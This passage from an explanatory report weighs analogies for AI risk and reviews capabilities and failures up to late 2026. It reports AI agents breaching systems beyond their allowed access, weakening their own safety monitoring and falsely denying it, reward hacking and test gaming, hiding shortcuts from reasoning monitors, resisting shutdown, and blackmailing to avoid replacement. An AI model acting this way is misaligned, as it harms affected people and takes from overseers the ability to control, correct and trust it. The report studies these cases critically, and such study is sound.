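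Unlike these comparisons, one by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), includes people who try to fool their examiner. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no trusted adult to ask, and must hire someone to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. The rest are schemers, who want the money and power for their own purposes.

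The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but couldn't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. If the child picks an applicant who decides things as the child would, the company gets a chief executive with an eight-year-old's judgement, or a schemer pretending to have it. The child could also give each applicant a trial period and keep the one who got the best results, but a schemer would behave well during the trial and change course after getting the job. The money may be gone before the child is old enough to see the mistake.

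The child stands for people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training, which searches through many possible models and keeps one that scores well. The analogy already has some experimental support for sycophants. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were in the child's position when they approved faulty programs that looked right to them. For the analogy to hold for schemers, a model must also have aims of its own that outlast training, and understand its situation well enough to hide them. Cotra notes that optimists find this part of the analogy too much like a story about people, and she herself calls the analogy imperfect.

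Developers also have options that the child lacks. They can run the same model on thousands of invented situations, wipe its memory between trials and look for clues in its internal workings. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests two more methods, which the child in the story could also use. The child could limit the hired person's authority or knowledge, or have the applicants criticise one another so that the child only needs to check simple facts. Both methods would help with today's models as much as with later ones.

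In Cotra's analogy, the child who must hire an adult never gets to practise on a weaker applicant. Hiring a ten-year-old first would be safe, but it would teach the child little about how to detect an adult's lies. Cotra reports that optimists expect many chances to practise on milder versions of the problem, while pessimists often expect only a couple of years between the first real schemers and models strong enough to decide humanity's future.

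The table sets these comparisons against the four tests.

| Compared with AI | Survivable, instructive failures? | Reacts to being tested? | Time from weak to strong | Does safety depend on the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet aircraft | Yes, at a cost in lives | No | Decades | Partly; fatigue and airflow are general |
| Overpopulated Mars | Yes | No | Generations | Partly |
| House cat | Yes | Hardly | Years, on LeCun's forecast | Unknown until somebody builds one |
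| Owl | Only while it is small | Not deliberately | Months | Yes, on an owl's instincts |
| Approaching aliens | Unknown | Unknown | No weak version | Yes, and nobody has seen them |
| Hired adult | No | Yes, deliberately | No weak version | Little; any applicant might lie |

LeCun and Ng compare AI to things that don't deceive an examiner. Russell and Cotra compare it to things that arrive at full strength, though AI systems have been getting stronger in public for years. Each choice builds in much of the conclusion, and none of the analogies covers the case that would matter most, which is something that grows in stages and at some stage begins to notice the tests.

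### Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton thinks control gets harder as AI gets smarter. Hinton has looked for cases in which such control works at all. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him telling a Las Vegas conference that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have". He had used the same example in late 2024 to show how rare such cases are. By August 2025 he was using it to propose that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

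A baby controls its mother in the sense that it can make her get up at night, but it has no plan for her to follow, can't tell good care from bad and can't correct her. She can also overrule the baby for its own good, as when she takes scissors away from it. In this report's terms, she is aligned with the baby's interests, but the baby doesn't oversee her. Hinton accepts this, and TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother".

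Hinton credits evolution with the mother's instincts, and evolution worked by trial and error on a vast scale over millions of years. Infants died when their mothers neglected them, but no single failure wiped out the species. The example therefore works because of the conditions that LeCun assumes and Hinton doubts. A baby also grows up to match its mother's abilities, whereas people would fall further behind AI. A mother also cannot rewrite her own instincts. In 2025 Hinton argued that most caring AI systems would not want to remove theirs, but in October 2026 he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

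Withers and Burt (2025), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, two letters to the *Guardian*, dispute that this is the only case, and Burt's letter discusses slavery and political oppression. LeCun uses a more everyday comparison. He argues that the cleverest people do not rule and mostly do not want to, and that politicians and managers direct staff who are cleverer than they are. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes his promise that people will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

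That example does show that a small advantage in intelligence doesn't settle who is in charge. But managers control able staff through contracts, courts, auditors and equally clever employees who can check the work, rather than through their own intelligence. Most failures are survivable, and people have had centuries to study them. Staff do react to being tested, though, and this sometimes defeats the controls. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, hid losses in a secret account while managers in London admired the reported profits. He also ran the office that recorded the trades. The bank lost more than £800 million and collapsed in 1995. Leeson wasn't exceptionally intelligent, and only had to understand the trades better than the people checking them.

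The staff member is still a better model than the baby for anyone who wants people to keep the power to correct an AI system. The analogy also suggests that people might do this with help from other systems about as capable as the one they are checking. But oversight of staff works among people of similar ability, and the analogy doesn't show that oversight would work across a much wider gap.

LeCun also argues that the wish to dominate comes from belonging to a hierarchical social species. Orangutans, he told TIME, are clever but have no desire to dominate anybody. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no such desire either, but it still has a reason to disable the person who might switch it off. Hinton shares Russell's worry. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them",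 not human well-being.

The ape comparison also raises a different worry, that more capable systems could harm people while pursuing other goals, as humans have harmed apes. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that they survive only because humans allow it. Orangutans are critically endangered, in large part because people with no wish to dominate them have cleared their forests for timber and palm oil.

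## How capable are present systems, and are they under control?

The incremental view holds that people should build weaker systems before superhuman ones and learn to control each kind before building the next. As of December 2026, developers have built systems that are far beyond the weaker stages in mathematics and programming but do not match a cat in physical skill. Developers also do not reliably control the systems they already have.

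### What the best systems can do

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero. It gives the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

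Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in a shared library of formal mathematics. They then ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

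None of these people had to read 17 million lines or match Claude's ability at mathematics. A weaker overseer can be sure about a stronger system's work when a reliable mechanical check exists, but few other jobs have one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress across a wider range of work with a measure called the *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

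P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The 50% time horizon is therefore the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs, since models usually finish several times faster than people do.

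METR's measured horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results for November 2026, when public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about seven hours. A model's success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

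Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons' growth rate looks more reliable than their length. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

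Models do worse on tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' own records show a similar split. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. Two months later, OpenAI published figures for its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a command line. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human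 help, the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such internal records with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI's staff saw in their own work and 41 times longer than those Google's staff saw in theirs. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its real work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

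The best systems are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at many ordinary office jobs. A system that fails often can still be hard to control, because somebody has to notice which attempts failed and what the system did during each attempt.

### How they compare with a cat

LeCun says cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and the ability to plan. Present systems clearly have some of these abilities, though not in the form LeCun has in mind.

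METR's longer tasks resemble debugging a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault, so whoever does the work has to remember what they have already tried. A model that completes such a task must in some sense plan and remember. But using a language model does not ordinarily change its network, whereas a cat that burns its paw on a stove learns from it for life. Developers make up for this by letting agents keep notes in files, which works well for software projects but badly for anything that is hard to put into words.

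Present systems fall short most clearly in dealing with the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said in April 2026 that these systems fool people by handling language well but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Park reports that in Seoul in October, LeCun said robots would need an entirely new kind of AI before they could do things nobody had trained them to do. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion to build such an AI, so he has a financial interest in this claim.

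Experiments from 2025 support LeCun on the size of the gap. In *V-JEPA 2*, which he co-wrote, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model controlled a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the desired result, it picked up a cup or a box and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. This was a real advance, but the arm still failed far more often than a cat misses a jump.

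*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested physical understanding without a robot, using pairs of short videos in which objects behaved either normally or impossibly, for example by vanishing behind a screen. People told the two apart almost perfectly, while most AI models did about as well as guessing. These results are about eighteen months old, and newer systems may well do better.

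A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be worse than a pet at judging whether a shelf will hold its weight, partly because of how developers train it. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score millions of practice attempts quickly and cheaply. A robot makes its attempts in real time, wears out, breaks things, and often needs a person to judge whether it succeeded. The internet also contains centuries of written mathematics but very little about how hard to grip an egg, which people know without being able to describe it.

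Mathematics is also more forgiving of failure. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a checker throws out every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Now suppose a robot has to make 50 movements in a row, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and cannot take any of them back. Its chance of finishing is

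0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

A model can be an excellent mathematician even if 99 in 100 of its attempts are wrong, because the wrong ones can be discarded. A robot handling dishes can't take back a drop, so even a 1% failure rate is too high. Animals have evolved for hundreds of millions of years in conditions like the robot's, where a single mistake can do lasting damage.

AI capabilities have not arrived in the order that a stage-by-stage approach to control assumes. LeCun predicted that cat-level systems would come first and human-level ones some years later, but developers built a system with superhuman mathematical ability before one as physically capable as a cat. Anyone who waits for a cat-level system before studying how to control superhuman ones will start after some superhuman systems are already in use.

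LeCun could answer that his stages apply only to the world-model systems he expects to replace language models. That would preserve his prediction, but the incremental view would then offer no guidance about the systems that companies are running today. The view works better if it applies to each ability separately. For example, developers would learn to control an agent that breaks into computers as well as a student does before they built one that does it better than any expert. People can check whether developers are following this version. An agent can break into a computer without understanding gravity, so LeCun's comparison with a cat is a poor guide to when this ability becomes dangerous.

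### What happened in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI's agents, with no person directing them, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

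On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation, but thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their task too doggedly.

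These cases do not give a failure rate. The 19 cases may be a tiny fraction of the enormous amount of work OpenAI's agents do. But the company could publish only the cases it had noticed, and people at the leading companies review very little of what agents do. Even a low failure rate would not show that the agents are under control, because a single breach of a health system is serious even if millions of other tasks went well.

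The Medicare breach did limited harm, which fits LeCun's expectation that early errors will be survivable. But people can learn from survivable errors only if they find out about them, and the Australian government did not know about the breach for about three months. At METR's rate of growth, time horizons nearly double in that period. Redesigning the Comet airliner took more than four years, enough time for at least 13 doublings at the same rate.

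A Google training run from the same year shows how a developer can misjudge whether a fix has worked. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

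The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training had made the reasoning less useful as a warning, though anyone watching only the first figure would have thought the penalty was a success. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

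The model could have produced this result without wanting to hide anything. Training penalised one kind of text, so the model produced less of it. In Seoul, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That may be enough for answers, because the text itself is the harm. But when a model acts, developers need its text as evidence of what it is doing, and training that changes the text can remove that evidence without stopping the behaviour.

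The same episode also supports learning by repair. Google found the mistake by measuring hidden shortcuts as well as open ones, and other developers can now avoid it. In separate tests, the finished model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. But Google could count hidden shortcuts only because it had another way to tell when the model took one. On a task too hard for anyone to check, Google would have had only the reassuring 61% figure.

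### Bad containment or loss of control?

In a Fortune interview published on 1 October, before OpenAI described the two monitoring cases, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. Developers had meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments where software can run without affecting anything outside, but he called these "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and said that talk of AI killing everyone was frightening the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also describes the interview.

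Others share much of LeCun's diagnosis. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Forlini (2026) reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* that the researcher complained the same week of a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. LeCun thought the security failings made the incidents less worrying, but the researcher named them among the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

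David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the same time and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His comparison implies a stricter standard than LeCun's comparison to jets. Regulators expect a nuclear plant's operator to show before start-up that the plant can survive the failure of important parts, so that safety doesn't depend on learning from meltdowns.

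LeCun's explanation is plausible for agents that got out of a test environment. Containing software is an old problem, and the people building AI have not always been the ones who know most about it. His explanation fits the October cases less well. Routine instructions are not a request to weaken safety monitoring, and it is hard to see who asked for a false denial. If "what they've been asked to do" means only pursuing an assigned task, it also describes Russell's coffee-fetching robot when it disables a person.

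Even if LeCun's explanation is correct, a leaky sandbox is a failure of control, because the overseers intended the agents to stay inside. His explanation concerns who was at fault and how hard the repair will be, but it does not show that the systems were under control. The agents that got out were far below the generally superhuman level.

If he is right, the next step is ordinary security engineering. Companies should hire people who know how to build sandboxes, give agents fewer permissions and fix each leak as they find it. None of this requires a theory of superhuman minds, and research on controlling much stronger systems could wait. But his explanation weakens his assumption that developers will not deploy systems they cannot make safe, because some of the richest companies in the field ran capable agents in badly built containment.

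It also means that developers have not yet met the incremental view's condition. Taken strictly, that condition would require them to control present agents before building stronger ones, yet LeCun opposes proposals to slow development. He can consistently hold both positions because he does not think language models lead to human-level AI.

The October cases and Google's training run suggest doing the work in a different order. In both, part of the difficulty was finding out what a system had done, which stronger containment would not solve. Researchers can study this problem now in existing models, so LeCun's complaint that there is nothing to study does not apply. Studying why an agent weakened its own monitoring helps repair a present system, as the incremental view recommends, and is also early work on overseeing a stronger one. Supporters of both views could fund the same project, though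 they might disagree about how many of its findings would still hold for a far more capable system.

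## Do lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?

Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and old video games. They also saw an early, clear example of reward hacking in a video game, and the best models of 2026 still hack their rewards. So at least one method and one failure have carried over from very weak systems to much stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that this record is a poor guide to a system that can escape correction.

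### From Atari games to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents using human judgments instead of a preset score. This allows training on tasks such as a backflip, which most people can judge but hardly anyone could define with a formula. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. One network learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned by trial and error to do what that network rated highly.

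The predictor gives each clip a score *r* and treats the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the answers people gave. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

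Contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Results were mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

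The project also ran into two problems that came back later. In one variation, a program that knew the game's true score made the comparisons in place of people, and the team collected them all at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. In another early experiment, one of the classic cases listed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that it seemed to be holding it. The researchers added lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Wen and colleagues found the same fault in language models seven years later, when RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, and no one has found an equally simple remedy for that.

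*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same formula, with 64,832 human comparisons, to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate people. The models trained on comparisons also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

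The 2020 team had to learn some things they could not have learned from Atari. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought poor, so this time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking that they agreed. The team also deliberately overtrained some models against the reward model. A little training against it improved the summaries, but with much more, people liked them less, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. The Pong agent had already shown that an agent's behaviour can move beyond what a fixed set of comparisons covers.

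In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF from summaries to instructions in general. Labellers preferred answers from the largest model trained this way to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the new models made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF then became standard for chatbots.

This history supports both learning by fixing problems and working on methods early. But although the systems became far more capable between 2017 and 2022, the people giving feedback could still judge most of what they saw throughout. The record therefore doesn't cover the case people worry about, where systems produce work that their raters can't judge.

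### From a boat race to the models of 2026

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, suggested human feedback as one remedy. Six months later, Amodei co-authored the paper on Atari and robots.

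The fault was already familiar. As DeepMind (2020) explains, points for hitting targets on the way can change which behaviour is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who would later disagree about Mars, had published a way to prevent this with Daishi Harada. One of their examples was a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, because its trainers rewarded it for heading towards the goal and took nothing away when it headed back. In the simplest version of their solution, the designer gives every position *s* a value Φ(s) and rewards a move from *s* to *s′* with

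F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

These rewards add up to zero around any loop, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. The result holds for any agent, however capable. But it assumes that the designer can write down the real goal and only wants to add encouragement along the way, and nobody can do that for a goal like "give a helpful answer".

A later theorem suggests why reward hacking is so hard to get rid of. Let *P* be the measure that training uses and *T* the thing people want, and let J be the average score of a way of behaving, π. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls the two measures hackable if some change of behaviour from π to π′ gives

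J_P(π′) > J_P(π) while J_T(π′) < J_T(π)

If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, there is always a change in behaviour that raises its score on one measure while lowering its score on the other, unless one of the measures is constant or both rank every behaviour identically. Almost any imperfect measure therefore leaves room for hacking, whatever the system's design. Only experiments can show whether training will find the hack.

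Some of those experiments use puzzles that are nearly a decade old. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Leike co-wrote, presented small grids in which an agent sees one reward while researchers keep a second, hidden score of what they want. Simple agents learned to collect the visible reward and did badly on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grids to language models as text. In a boat race modelled on CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a rewarding square. It wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but it carried on. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed its laps. The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward, and the gap between the two scores grew.

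The prompts did not mention the goal, so some of these failures may come from confusion. When the researchers told a different Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told.

Larger models do the same on realistic work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, in which the model could see the whole scoring program. Asking it to stop barely helped. In a table that Rogero reproduces from METR, the hacking rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when METR asked the model to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

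How often models cheat depends on how developers trained them and on how hard the task is. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models and found that they cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%, and that rates differed widely between styles of training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in a sealed environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were apparently also trying to cheat on a test.

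Rogero concludes that no remedy has yet kept up with growing capability. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, so he is not neutral, but he also reports evidence that doesn't suit MIRI's case. Two comparisons found that more capable models generally hack more, though each found one company whose models were an exception. A third found that more capable models hack less.

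The newest models may be a real improvement. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On a benchmark built to tempt models to cheat, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model. At first peralice mistook some of the cheating for grading errors, because the model gave convincing descriptions of its solutions that did not match the code.

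LeCun expects people to fix faults that appear while systems are weak. The boat's fault was harmless, funny and obvious, and thousands of researchers knew about it. Ten years later, developers have made it rarer in some models but have not eliminated it. Finding a fault early helps only if someone then finds a fix that also works on the next system.

### A prediction made before there was a system to test

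In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom later named this idea *instrumental convergence*. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Nobody in 2008 had a system that could have tested the claim.

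A simple count shows why it might be true. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose among *n* other outcomes. If somebody assigns values to all these outcomes at random, the chance that being switched off comes out best is

1 / (n + 1)

With nine other outcomes, that is one in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions of this in 2021 for systems that choose the best possible action. But developers do not pick goals at random, and a trained model need not choose the best action for any goal. Turner has warned against reading the theorem as a forecast about trained models.

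In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. It gave them a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown script, which they were able to edit. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind thought this might have happened because the instructions didn't make clear whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they stated that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied every time.

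The same year, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where each read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

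Good behaviour can mislead researchers too. One of the 2017 grids contains a square where people may switch the agent off and a button that disables the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score on this grid, as though it accepted being switched off. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect.

The theorists correctly identified a behaviour to test for, years before anyone could run the tests, which counts against LeCun's claim that such discussion is empty without a design. The tests are weaker support for the theory itself, because researchers contrived the situations, and an agent that avoids shutdown to finish its problems may no longer do so once its instructions are worded better. Omohundro would say that this is exactly what he predicted, since the agent stays on only as a means of finishing the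 task. But if clearer wording is enough to change the behaviour, present models do not have the persistent drive that worries people most.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), Yudkowsky says people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but says they can't learn from a failure at the dangerous level because no one would survive it. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would eventually work out which ideas were sound.

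He also argues that many problems will appear too late to study safely. A system can't deceive its developers until it is capable enough to understand them. If nobody knows how many other problems will appear before deception does, a reasonable guess is about half. The rest would then first appear in systems that could already hide them. This estimate depends entirely on treating deception as a typical problem. If deception is one of the last problems to appear, developers will meet most of the others in systems that can't yet hide them.

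Paul Christiano answered later that month. He agreed that people get only one try at the critical level, but disagreed that they can learn little from experiments before it. He argued that researchers already had small-scale examples of alignment failures, open theoretical questions, and clear goals they had not yet reached in understanding networks' internal workings. He thought the real difference from ordinary engineering was that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead, because a misaligned AI can sell very well, unlike a bridge that doesn't stand up. In his view, this made the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

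The history of reward hacking fits Christiano's description. Researchers have learned a lot about it, and companies have kept releasing models that do it.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on a step that he shares with several others, which is that a system that cannot yet escape correction gives only limited evidence about one that can. An aligned system behaves well in a test. So does a misaligned system that understands its position, because bad behaviour would only lead its developers to retrain it. Suppose that such a system nevertheless slips up with probability *q* on each test, and that an aligned one never does. After *n* independent tests without a slip,

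odds of misalignment = original odds × (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 20%, and a misaligned system has a 5% chance, *q*, of failing each test. Then 60 clean tests reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If *q* is zero, it stays at 20%. If a system that recognises one of the tests would recognise them all, 60 tests provide little more evidence than one. Christiano's optimism about experiments requires *q* to stay well above zero while people are still learning. Yudkowsky expects *q* to fall as systems become more capable, which would make tests least informative for the systems where people most need them.

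When peralice added one sentence to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had almost no effect on the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audits of a sister model, Mythos 5.2, found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for earlier models. cheema complains that the company did not report how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

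peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave, which would not require the model to hide anything. Still, a model that cheats less when it knows that somebody is measuring its conduct is an early, mild form of what Yudkowsky described. It is also a point for Christiano, since an outsider found it with little effort, by adding a single line to a prompt.

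### Does capability generalise further than alignment?

In 2022, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave another reason to expect lessons from weaker systems to stop working. He thinks that at some point an AI's abilities will quickly extend to many fields its training did not cover, and that its alignment won't extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares and Yudkowsky expect the difference because experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will see bridges fall, so anything that gets better at predicting the world ends up with roughly the same physics. But many different goals lead to the same good behaviour on the cases that trainers check. A system that wants to help the user behaves the same way as one that wants a high grade until the two goals conflict.

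Their main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which left humans with a taste for sex and sweet food. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Human abilities carried over to chemistry and medicine, but the "goal" of passing on genes did not.

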